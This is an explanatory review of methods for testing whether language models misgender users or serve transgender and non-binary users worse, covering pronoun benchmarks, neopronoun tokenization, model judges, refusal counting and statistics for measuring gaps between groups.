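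The multiple-choice task gave each model a sentence with a name and a pronoun, and asked whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer, "male", for 98.5% of sentences that combined he with a masculine name, but for only 41.7% of those that combined he with a feminine name. Qwen 2.5 fell from 98.3% to 52.8%, while GPT-4o stayed above 98%. The lower scores for feminine names matter for transgender men who have kept a feminine first name, and a test that compared only average scores for each pronoun would hide them. The marking is doubtful, however, because someone called Abigail who uses he may be non-binary, which makes "non-binary" a defensible answer. The published scores do not separate that answer from "female".

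Kotek and colleagues tested something closer to everyday use. They paid 100 people in Ireland, India and the United States to write 640 messages, emails and notes, averaging 66 words each. In April 2025 they asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each one, once as journalism and once to make it funnier. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified the pronouns in the results, and the researchers also checked them by hand.

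When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the main person in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced "he" or "she", usually in line with stereotypes. In one email about a Mrs. Thompson who used "they", GPT-4o kept "they" inside a quotation but wrote "she" in its own sentences. Kotek and colleagues did not test neopronouns.

None of these works tested a model released in 2026, so their results show how much the leading chatbots had improved by mid-2025, but not how the stronger ones of late 2026 perform.

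### How splitting words contributes to the failures

Most language models use byte-pair encoding to build their list of tokens. The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, until the list reaches a fixed size. A rare word like "xem" therefore stays split into "x" and "em", which also occur in many unrelated words.

Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, counted an average of 1.20 tokens per word for the forms of he and she, and 1.87 for neopronouns. They tested four open Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 97% for he but never reached 1% for xe. The models did not process xe as a pronoun and made basic grammatical errors with it. They chose the wrong form, such as "xem" where the sentence needed "xe", in more than three quarters of cases. In at least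 85% of cases they preferred a version with a stray word in front, as in "the xe".

To test whether splitting was a cause, the researchers added every form of the neopronoun to the token list as a whole word and trained the models further on text that contained neopronouns. Accuracy was as high as 58.4%, compared with 14.1% after further training with the usual split tokens. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the tokens and measured the effect.

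Splitting is only part of the explanation. An accuracy of 58.4% still leaves many errors, and RUFF found low scores for "they", a very common word. Splitting also doesn't rule out good performance. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 99.8% on "thon", a neopronoun that Pythia's token list splits in two, although Claude's own list may differ.

Split words also complicate the probability method. Suppose a text with "them" has 12 tokens and a total log-probability of −30.0, while the same text with "xem" has 13 tokens and a total of −31.2. The "them" version has the higher total, but the "xem" version has the higher average per token (−2.4 against −2.5). The choice between total and average therefore decides whether the test counts the model as misgendering someone who uses xe. Testers should report which one they used and ideally show that the result holds for both.

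### Where the two methods disagree

Subramonian and colleagues converted MISGENDERED, TANGO and RUFF so that each could be run with both the probability method and the generation method, and tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items overall, and on 24.2% of items with the pronoun xe.

Two methods can agree on four items in five mostly by chance. If they are unrelated and each marks 90% of items correct, they will agree on 82% of items. The researchers therefore also used a correlation that accounts for chance agreement. It was close to 0 for almost every model and pronoun on MISGENDERED, and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.76 on TANGO. This is probably because the blanks for TANGO came from sentences the models had written themselves, while MISGENDERED uses sentences the models would seldom write.

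Two of the researchers then judged 2,400 continuations by hand, agreeing on 96% of a shared sample. The first-pronoun rule often fell short of that standard because it missed wrong pronouns later in the text and counted pronouns that referred to other people.

They also found problems that counting pronouns would miss. Models frequently avoided pronouns and repeated the person's name or occupation instead. Llama 3.1 70B did this especially often for xe, although it used the other pronouns correctly. Some continuations added gendered words, such as calling Elizabeth "a girl" just after a statement that Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him/his. In an example from Kotek and colleagues, a message used singular they for a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, and Gemini replaced Mr. Jackson with a family, "the Jacksons". The pronoun in the output was still "they", so a simple count would have marked it correct.

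The generation method is the better guide for a chatbot because chatbots write text. Subramonian and colleagues recommend matching the test to the use. The probability method is still useful for finding causes, as in the work on split words, but developers cannot use it to determine how many biographies will contain an error.

### Comparing pronoun groups

These measurement errors matter more because they affect some pronouns more than others. A continuation about Sam's students can easily contain a plural "they", which the first-pronoun rule counts as correct use for Sam, but it will hardly ever contain a stray "xe". The rule can therefore make a model look better at using "they" than "xe" even if it treats both the same.

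Avoidance causes a larger problem. Suppose a tester collects 100 biographies for people who use he and 100 for people who use xe. In the first group, 90 use the right pronoun, 4 use a wrong one and 6 use none. In the second group, the figures are 60, 10 and 30. The same 200 biographies yield three different gaps:

| What the tester reports | he | xe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies with a wrong pronoun | 4% | 10% | 6 |
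| Biographies with the right pronoun | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Right pronoun, among biographies that use any | 96% | 86% | 10 |

Each of these is valid but answers a different question. The first counts insults and errors that the user must correct. The second also counts biographies that repeat "Sam" in every sentence, which are clumsy but do not misgender anyone. Testers should publish all three counts for each pronoun group so readers can calculate whichever gap they need. They should also count conflicting gendered nouns, and list wrong forms of the right pronoun ("hers grading policy") separately because these are grammatical errors, not misgendering.

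Scoring rules can favour one group by design. Kotek and colleagues allowed a model to replace any pronoun with "they". In one of their examples, a florist who was "he" in the original became "they" in the rewrite without it counting as an error. The researchers acknowledge that some people would experience this as misgendering. The rule counts a change from "they" to "he" as an error, but the score for "he" leaves out the reverse change, which a transgender man might mind very much.

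Results can also conflict between neopronouns and between languages. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models in German, which marks gender on nouns and articles as well as pronouns. Average accuracy was 66.5% for er (he), 63.2% for sie (she), 66.7% for the neopronoun xier and 23.5% for another neopronoun, en. The gap between he and she that RUFF found in English was not significant in German. The difference between er and xier was not significant either, but scores for xier varied almost three times as much. Some models or settings may therefore serve people who use xier far worse than people who use er, even though the averages are nearly equal.

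### Whether pronouns belong in a quality score

Some people regard using a person's stated pronouns as basic courtesy, while others object to neopronouns or to the idea of gender identity behind them. Mewes and colleagues openly hold that misgendering is impolite and harmful, and that models should respect pronouns as part of a person's identity. Someone who rejects that view could object that a score built on it measures agreement with a social position rather than product quality.

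Defining the right pronouns more narrowly, as the ones the user stated, avoids most of this dispute. Testers can then check pronouns like any other personal detail. If a user gives her surname as Nguyen and her job as head of payroll, a biography with another surname or job is wrong. A biography that says "she" after the user has asked for "they" is wrong for the same reason. This standard requires no theory of gender and applies equally to everyone, so calling a man "they" after he has said he uses "he" is also an error.

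Fidelity can also cover some cases in which nobody has stated a pronoun. GPT-4o had no basis for writing "himself" about the hunter, so a tester can count the pronoun as an invented detail, just as they would an invented age. The definition is less helpful when sources conflict, for example if a user writes "he" about a colleague whose own website uses "they". Testers also can't use it to decide which new forms a language should adopt. German speakers have not agreed on gender-neutral forms, and Mewes and colleagues describe their dataset as a diagnostic tool, not an authority on correct usage.

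Measuring fidelity doesn't settle how much a wrong pronoun should count relative to, say, a wrong formula. In any index that combines pronoun use with other measures, such as the Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI), the weights determine this. If pronoun items make up a tenth of a combined score, a 30-point gap in pronoun fidelity shifts the total by only 3 points, which a reader who sees only the total could easily miss. Publishing the pronoun score separately makes the gap visible and lets readers who disagree about how much pronouns matter apply their own weights.

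## Scoring whether the answers are equally good

A good answer to most requests contains no pronoun for the user, so a model with perfect pronoun scores can still give some users bad answers. Suppose two users ask the spreadsheet question about total pay. One gets the correct formula, =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B40,C2:C40). The other gets a longer, friendlier explanation with =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B39,C2:C39), which leaves out the last employee. An evaluator would find the mistake by running both formulas but not by comparing word counts, and someone rating the answers for clarity might prefer the wrong one.

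Testers can choose from five main kinds of measure: accuracy, refusal rates, ratings by people or a model judge, surface features such as length, and classifiers that predict the user's group from the answer. Each misses problems that another would catch.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Accuracy is the easiest measure to defend, because the right answer does not depend on anyone's taste. It works only when a tester can check the answer, which excludes most letters, plans and stories. An accurate answer can also be rude or hard to follow.

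Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, measured accuracy as part of a wider test of 22 models. They wrote 11 versions of each of 100 school-level maths problems that mention one named person, using he, she, they and eight neopronouns. The pronouns do not affect the solution, so accuracy should stay the same. The evidence is indirect, though, because the pronouns refer to a character in the problem and not to the user.

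In these tests, from 2024 and 2025, average accuracy was 92% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, 85% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 80% for GPT-4o. For most models, average accuracy varied little between pronouns, but results on individual problems were less consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved more than 80 of the 100 problems in every version, but it solved others only with some pronouns. Sampling explains part of this inconsistency. Several models also solved problems with he, she or they but failed the same problems with neopronouns. Shan and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar pronouns still cause some trouble.

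Another possible cause is that substituting pronouns damaged the question, as seems to have happened in one altered problem. Jack buys books, and then "vi sells vir back at the end of the year for $500". "Vir" stands where the sentence needs "them", meaning the books, so a wrong answer would be poor evidence of how a model treats people who use vi.

Shan and colleagues summarise the 11 accuracies in one score, 1/(1 + CV), where CV is the standard deviation of the accuracies (a measure of spread) divided by their mean. Equal accuracy for all pronouns gives a score of 1. The score falls only slightly when a model does badly with a single set of pronouns. A model with 86% accuracy for ten sets and 77% for the eleventh would score 0.97, the same as Claude 4 Sonnet, so the score alone cannot show whether Claude has such a gap. For models with low average accuracy, even small differences lower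 the score sharply. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 0.53, although its accuracies averaged 2% and had a standard deviation of only about two percentage points. Publishing the accuracy for each set of pronouns avoids both problems.

### What one index conceals

Shan and colleagues' index is the average of seven scores, each between 0 and 1, including the maths score. The table shows all seven for two models with the same overall result.

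| Score | What a model must do to score highly | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | Keep to the pronouns in a text, equally well for all 11 sets | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment neutrality | Continue a text in an equally positive or negative tone for every pronoun | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Non-toxicity | Continue a text with equal toxicity for every pronoun | 0.93 | 0.92 |
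| Counterfactual fairness | Keep a similar meaning when the pronoun changes | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Stereotypical association | Use all pronouns equally for a friend with a given trait, hobby or favourite colour | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Occupational fairness | Use all pronouns equally for a friend with a given job | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Performance equality | Solve maths problems equally well for every pronoun | 0.97 | 0.97 |
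| Index | Average of the seven | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is far behind on pronoun recognition, partly because almost half of its continuations contained no pronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet is behind on pronouns for friends with particular jobs, where it wrote "she" 72% of the time. These differences cancel out in the average, but someone who uses xe and wants a biography would care much more about pronoun recognition than about whether the model assumes that a plumber is a man.

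Several of the scores measure how similar the answers are across pronouns, regardless of their quality. Despite its name, the non-toxicity score measures how much toxicity varies between pronouns, so a model that was equally toxic for every pronoun would get a perfect 1. The scores for sentiment and similar meaning do not subtract the ordinary variation between a model's answers, which usually differ even when it continues the same text twice with the same pronoun.

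The two scores about friends set an odd target, since a model would have to write "thon" as often as "he" to get full marks. No model wrote a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. Shan and colleagues also interpret the stereotype score inconsistently. Under their formula a higher number means less bias, but their appendix treats the highest score, 0.72 for Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, as a sign of strong stereotyping. GPT-2 can barely do arithmetic, but it beat Claude 4 Sonnet on both of these scores, with 0.64 and 0.57, which makes up for much of what it loses on other scores.

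### Refusals and missing answers

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Outright refusals are easy to count, but a model can also avoid a question by making general remarks and telling the user to consult a professional. Some refusals are justified, so a fair comparison uses requests that the model should answer for anyone.

Testers also have to decide how to treat refusals when they calculate other scores. For example, a model might get 100 questions from users of "he" and 100 from users of "xe". It refuses 2 questions from the "he" group and answers 83 correctly, and it refuses 12 from the "xe" group and answers 76 correctly. If testers drop the refusals before scoring, accuracy is 85% for "he" and 86% for "xe", which makes the "xe" group seem slightly better off. Across all the questions, accuracy is 83% for "he" and 76% for "xe", so dropping refusals reverses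 the direction of the gap.

How refusals are counted can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% on a set of biology questions with no adjustment for refusals and 83.8% with refusals counted as correct. Refusals are unusually common on those questions because they concern biological weapons, but the same choice arises in any test.

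Shan and colleagues ignored refusals when they scored sentiment and toxicity, so their index doesn't show whether models refused more often for some pronouns. They also left out DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, because it often commented on a text instead of continuing it. For example, when given a text about Sophia and "his book", it commented on the mismatch between name and pronoun. Excluding a model that doesn't follow instructions is reasonable when comparing continuations, but a quality-of-service test should count this behaviour, because a man called Sophia who wanted help with his author profile would experience it as worse service.

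### Ratings of real requests by a model judge

Many requests have no single correct answer, so a person or a model has to rate the answers. People can judge whether a cover letter is usable or a reply is condescending, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. A model judge can rate hundreds of thousands of answers, but its ratings are useful only if they resemble those people would give.

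In the 2024 OpenAI study (conference version 2025), Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to judge answer quality. They took the first message from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. They used only the first message because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. GPT-4o then rated answers from the smaller GPT-4o mini on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and politeness. Across 100,000 random English conversations, they found no statistically significant difference in quality by gender or race.

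Using real requests is a major strength, because the results reflect what people ask for and not what researchers imagine. OpenAI concluded in its public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), that the answers were "equally high-quality". That slightly overstates the finding, which is that any average difference was too small for this judge to detect. With 100,000 conversations, a large average difference between typically male and female names is unlikely, but a difference confined to a rare kind of request could still disappear in the average. The study covers only two genders, and the names give no information about transgender or non-binary users.

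Replaying a message under a new name also keeps the original wording. The researchers acknowledge that if women and men phrase requests differently, and the model responds to the phrasing, this method will not detect any resulting difference in the answers.

Eloundou and colleagues measured harmful stereotypes separately. The judge saw two answers to the same request and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Chance alone can produce such pairs. Suppose a model responds to an ambiguous question with an answer about education half the time and one about engineering the other half, regardless of the user's name. A quarter of random pairs will then give the education answer to the woman and the engineering answer to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse. They therefore subtracted the share of reverse pairs from the share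 of stereotypical ones, which gives zero in this example.

The net rate was below 0.1% of pairs for random English requests. It was highest for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The final models had between a twelfth and a third as much bias as versions without reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. A low stereotype rate does not show that the answers are equally good, because the judge could find no stereotype in the two spreadsheet answers even though one of them would leave an employee out of the payroll total.

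### When the judge knows who received which answer

A model judge can be biased. Eloundou and colleagues at first told the judge which answer had gone to the woman and which to the man, and it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the genders, it often labelled the swapped pair harmful too, although the two verdicts could not both be right.

They solved this by hiding who had received which answer. The judge had to decide which answer would stereotypically go to each group, or whether neither would. They also showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results, in case it favoured the first answer.

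To check GPT-4o as a judge, human raters scored a sample of 50 pairs for gender stereotypes. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating, and male and female raters gave similar averages. For racial stereotypes, the correlation ranged from 0.75 for Asian and white names to 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. It was also weak for descriptions such as "simple language". Good agreement on one kind of judgement therefore does not ensure good agreement on another, and a correlation for stereotypes about men and women cannot validate ratings of answers to non-binary users.

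How closely the scores agree with people's also depends on which model is the judge. On gender stereotypes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. The smallest Llama 3.1 model had a correlation of only 0.26.

Hiding the cue from the judge takes more work in a test of gender identity because the answer may repeat it, as in "As a non-binary person, you may..." Before the judge sees the text, the tester can remove such phrases and replace every pronoun for the user with the same placeholder. This also removes pronoun errors and patronising remarks, so the tester has to score those separately.

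To measure any bias that remains, the tester can show the judge the same 200 answers twice, labelled once as replies to people who use *he* and once as replies to people who use *xe*. Suppose the average rating is 8.1 out of 10 with one label and 7.8 with the other. The answers are identical, so the 0.3-point difference comes from the judge. If the judge also saw these labels in the main test and that test found a 0.4-point gap, most of the gap could be the judge's bias.

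Judges cannot assess some answers without the cue. For example, a judge who does not know that a transgender man takes hormones could prefer the wrong medical advice. Human experts who know the relevant facts are better judges of such answers, but human raters have biases too. Eloundou and colleagues balanced their raters between men and women for the gender ratings and by race for the racial ones. A test of service to transgender and non-binary people should include them as raters, especially when it scores tone and respect.

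Automatic scoring tools need the same caution. Shan and colleagues scored sentiment with one program, then repeated the analysis with another. The two sets of neutrality scores correlated at 0.785 across the 22 models, but Qwen 3's score fell from 0.758 to 0.466. Both programs processed texts that contained the pronouns, so the scores could reflect an unfamiliar pronoun as well as the tone around it.

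### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced in 2024 that its name-based method had become part of its standard tests. The GPT-5.6 card, dated July 2026, includes a version of it. In this version, the user says "Hi, I'm" and a name such as Brian or Ashley, the model greets them, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o compares the answers for male and female names and rates them for harmful stereotypes.

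This is the only test in the card's section on bias. It includes no transgender or non-binary users, and it does not score whether the answers are equally accurate or useful. OpenAI presents the results only as a chart.

The test uses more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers these requests about ten times harder than ordinary ones, so it divides the measured rate by ten to estimate bias in normal use. That estimate depends on the ratio staying the same for newer models. The requests that expose stereotypes in a 2026 model may differ from those that did in a 2024 model. The judge also dates from 2024, and the published comparison with human raters used answers from models of that period.

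OpenAI has the means to test more. Elsewhere in the card, it describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, to predict how often the model will break content rules. The estimated rates go as low as 8.6 per 100,000 replies, for harassment. OpenAI could similarly add a statement of gender identity or a control cue to real conversations and compare the quality of the replies. The card is evidence only of OpenAI's practice in July 2026, and other developers may test different things.

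### When a different answer is a worse one

Length, reading level and formality are easy to measure, and the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. But they are hard to interpret, because a shorter answer may be incomplete or pleasantly concise.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field studied 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. One used features that earlier research associates with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other used a more direct style associated with men. They then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

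The style associated with women generally drew plainer answers, with shorter words and a lower reading level. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal. The differences were often small. In a follow-up experiment, GPT-4's emails had a reading level of about US grade 9.6 for one style and 9.9 for the other. The researchers also describe the answers as shorter, but the main experiment showed a significant difference in word count only for GPT-4's emails.

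In the follow-up, they added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name. The name had no significant effect on any of these measures. Eloundou and colleagues did find a tiny effect of names on language. Their judge rated the answer for the female name as simpler in 53% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. A few hundred requests would not reliably reveal a difference that small.

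To find out whether the plainer documents were worse, Van Koevering and Field showed GPT-4 pairs of job applications and resignation letters without saying which style of request had produced them. It judged how the authors came across:

| Question about the author | Request in style associated with women | Request in style associated with men | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent | 11 | 25 | 67 |
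| Smarter | 13 | 28 | 64 |
| More senior | 34 | 45 | 26 |
| More powerful | 34 | 39 | 32 |

Most pairs were ties on competence and intelligence. Among the rest, the direct style won about two thirds of the time. If neither style had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 11 would occur about 3% of the time. This is some evidence of a disadvantage, but it comes from 105 pairs, a single judge and one model's documents, none of which were emails. The judge also assessed only the impression the author makes, not whether the letter was accurate or likely to get someone an interview. Having recruiters rate the applications without seeing the requests would be a better test.

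Some of the rewritten requests may also have been unrealistic. Three people rated how realistic the requests seemed, from 1 to 5. The direct versions averaged 4.33, close to the 4.37 for real requests, but the versions in the style associated with women averaged only 3.35. One request for a cover letter contained "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?" in consecutive sentences. The models may have responded to this exaggeration as well as to the features of real women's writing.

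Some rewrites also changed what the user seemed to want. "Let's compose an email together" sounds like the start of a conversation, and the model offered to help before it gave a draft. This offer makes the whole reply less formal, even if the email is just as good. Testers who compare documents should first remove any such text around them.

These results cannot be extended to non-binary people, because Van Koevering and Field studied only styles associated with men and women. They note that few researchers have measured how language varies among people of other genders.

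### Guessing the user's group from the answer

A tester who doesn't know what kind of difference to look for can train a program called a classifier to predict a user's group from the answer they received. The classifier is trained on many answers labelled with the user's group, then tested on answers it has not seen. If the answers do not differ between two equally large groups, it should be right about half the time.

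In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), Wang, Bradley and colleagues used this method on six models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote emails to a university librarian that asked, for instance, how a sports team got its name. They signed each email with a typically male or female name and stated whether the sender was a student, a member of staff or someone else. They collected about 2,500 replies per model and removed titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.", which would have revealed the sender's gender. They then used three types of classifier to look for patterns in the replies' most representative words.

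For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller open models, no classifier guessed the user's sex significantly better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, one classifier was right 55% of the time because of the word "dear", which appeared in 66.2% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men. Going by these percentages, the word roughly doubled the odds that the user was female. Wang and colleagues write that it made a female user about 2,700 times more likely, but that number comes from a regression on rescaled word frequencies.

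A result near chance is more convincing if the same classifiers can find differences elsewhere, and here they could. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies, one classifier identified which of six library user roles the user had 54% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

A classifier can detect differences that nobody thought to measure, but it does not determine whether they are harmful. For example, it could detect that some emails start with "Dear", which hardly makes them worse. It can also miss serious errors. This method counted words and ignored their order, so a reply with the wrong population for a city could look the same as a correct one. The two spreadsheet formulas would be just as hard to tell apart, because almost all the words around them could be identical.

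The emails covered only men and women. To adapt the method to gender identity, a tester would have to remove any repetition of the cue from the answers, or the classifier would succeed just by finding "they/them" or "non-binary". Control cues are useful here too. If a classifier can tell replies to "I am left-handed" from replies to "I am right-handed" as easily as replies to "I am non-binary" from replies to "I am a man", the model may be responding to personal details in general.

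## Computing the gap and its uncertainty

Once every answer has a score, the tester can average the scores for each group and compare the averages. Testers use several formulas for the comparison, and two of them can rank the same pair of chatbots in opposite orders. Each result also needs an estimate of its uncertainty, which is easy to get wrong when there are many groups, a group is small, or the answers are related to one another.

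### Difference, ratio, worst group and range

Let *a* be a group's accuracy, so that its error rate is 1 − *a*. The four usual summaries are:

- **Difference:** *a* for the group minus *a* for the comparison group
- **Ratio of error rates:** (1 − *a*) for the group divided by (1 − *a*) for the comparison group
- **Worst-group score:** the lowest *a* among all groups
- **Range:** the highest *a* minus the lowest *a*

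The table applies them to two invented chatbots. The difference and the ratio compare users of they with users of he.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for he, they and xe | 99%, 98%, 98% | 75%, 70%, 78% |
| Difference, they minus he | −1 point | −5 points |
| Ratio of error rates, they to he | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Worst-group score | 98% | 70% |
| Range | 1 point | 8 points |

B has the larger gap when measured by the difference, but A has the larger gap when measured by the ratio, because a fall in accuracy from 99% to 98% doubles the errors. Suppose each user asks 300 questions a month. With A, a user who goes by "they" gets 6 wrong answers and a user who goes by "he" gets 3. With B, the figures are 90 and 75. The difference reflects the number of extra errors, 3 a month with A and 15 with B, which is usually what matters to the user. The ratio is more useful when errors are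 rare and serious, as with dangerous medical advice.

Yeh et al. (2024) describe the difference and the ratio as the two common ways to measure unfairness between groups. The ratio depends on which metric the tester uses. Fairlearn divides the lowest group value by the highest, so 1 means equality. For he and they in Chatbot A, it would give 0.99 for accuracies and 0.5 for error rates.

Ratios become unstable when events are rare. If A's figures came from 400 questions per group, they would represent 4 and 8 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.6 to 6.6, so the data would be consistent with anything from fewer errors for "they" to more than six times as many. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), a ratio-based measure had a finite value for only one model on a dataset about race and social class, because favourable outcomes were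 so rare.

The worst-group score has no comparison group. A developer could close B's gap between "they" and "he" by making the chatbot worse for users of "he", but the worst-group score would stay at 70%. The range covers all groups in one number but does not show which groups are far apart. B's 8-point range is the gap between "xe" and "they", rather than a gap involving "he".

### Why the range exaggerates

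The range also tends to overstate the true gap, because chance alone spreads out the groups' scores. Suppose a tester compares eight pronoun groups, each with its own 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is exactly 80% for all of them. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest of the eight scores, and its expected value is about 2.85 standard errors, or 8 points, although the true range is zero.

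One such set of results is 84%, 82.5%, 81%, 80.5%, 80%, 79%, 77.5% and 75.5%, a range of 8.5 points. If the tester compares the best group with the worst without accounting for how they were selected, the p-value is about 0.03, and the tester reports a significant gap. A chi-squared test of whether the eight results vary more than expected by chance gives a p-value of about 0.50.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that every summary of disparity across many groups that they examined overstates the true disparity, including the range, the ratio of highest to lowest and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The overstatement grows as groups get smaller, so a tester who splits the same users into more groups will tend to find a larger disparity even if the model has not changed.

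Subtracting the groups' average squared standard error corrects the variance. The eight results above have a variance of 7.3 squared points and an average squared standard error of 8.0, so the corrected variance is slightly negative, which Lum and colleagues would report as zero.

Confidence intervals need a separate correction. Testers often use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the collected data and recalculates the result for each. The collected data already contain random variation, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with the same true accuracy in every group. Across 1,000 repetitions, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero, even when the researchers applied the simple correction to each new sample. When they also subtracted the variation added by the bootstrap, 99.7% of the intervals contained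 zero. On a real dataset about income, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by race and age in how often a model recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero.

Researchers still use the largest gap between any two groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses this measure but warns that averages for small groups are noisy, and recommends bootstrap intervals. Lum and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary bootstrap intervals may not be enough.

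The same upward bias affects scores based on spread, such as the maths score in Shan and colleagues' index. GPT-2 scored 0.53 with an average accuracy of 2%. If a model's true accuracy were exactly 2% for every pronoun and its results varied independently, it would be expected to score only about 0.59 on 100 problems per pronoun. Most of GPT-2's apparent inequality could therefore be due to chance.

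A tester can avoid these problems by choosing a comparison group in advance and reporting every group's difference from it.

### Sending every group the same items

In a counterfactual test, every group gets the same questions, so the tester should subtract one group's score from the other's on each question. The model will probably fail a hard question whichever pronouns the user has stated, and the subtraction cancels out that shared difficulty.

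Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models, and it works equally well for one model with two cues. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages and *r* is the correlation between the two groups' scores across questions, then:

standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

With 500 questions and 80% accuracy, each group's average has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the two groups had separate questions, *r* would be 0 and the gap would have a standard error of 2.5 points. With the same questions and an *r* of 0.8, the gap's standard error falls to 1.1 points. To get that precision with separate questions, the tester would need 2,500 per group.

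A correlation of 0.8 at this accuracy means the two groups' results differ on only 32 of the 500 questions. Suppose the model is right only for "he" on 21 of these and only for "they" on the other 11. The gap is 10 questions, or 2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.2. A tester who ignored the pairing would report an interval from −3.0 to 7.0 for the same answers.

Pairing also shrinks the false range. If all eight pronoun groups had received the same 200 questions, again with a correlation of 0.8, the expected range would be 3.6 points instead of 8.

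### Collecting several answers to each item

The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, since a different set might have shown a larger or smaller gap, and from the random sampling of answers. Collecting several answers to each question reduces only the uncertainty from sampling answers.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

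Repetition can help more when the tester also pairs the questions, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that sampling usually contributed more to the uncertainty of a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. Without either technique, two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, had to differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers lowered this to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

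In the 500-question example, five answers per question would cut the standard error of the gap from 1.1 to 0.5 points if sampling caused all the disagreements between the groups. If sampling caused only half of them, the standard error would fall only to 0.9, because the other half would come from questions on which the cue changes the model's chance of success.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent observations. According to *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), treating *R* answers to each question as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (*R* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. The spreadsheet test described earlier had 200 tasks and five answers per prompt, or 1,000 answers for each cue. If ρ is 0.8, the factor is 4.2, and those answers measure the accuracy for one cue about as precisely as 238 separate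 tasks would. To calculate the gap between two cues, the tester averages the five scores for each task and cue, subtracts one cue's average from the other's for each task, and calculates the standard error from the 200 differences.

Some testers instead lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. In one of his examples, a model's average accuracy on true-or-false questions is 67% at the normal setting and 75% at temperature zero, where it always picks the likelier answer. Testing at temperature zero would therefore overstate the accuracy for users who get the normal setting.

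### How many items a test needs

Before running a test, the tester should calculate how large a gap it could detect. Power is the probability that a test finds a significant result when a gap of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With a 5% significance level, the required number of questions is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

Here *d* is the gap to detect, written as a proportion, and *V* is the variance of the difference between two scores. If the scores come from separate questions and accuracy is 80%, *V* is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. If they come from the same questions and have a correlation of 0.8, *V* is 0.064.

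| True gap | Separate questions, per group | Same questions for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 1,300 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 5,000 |

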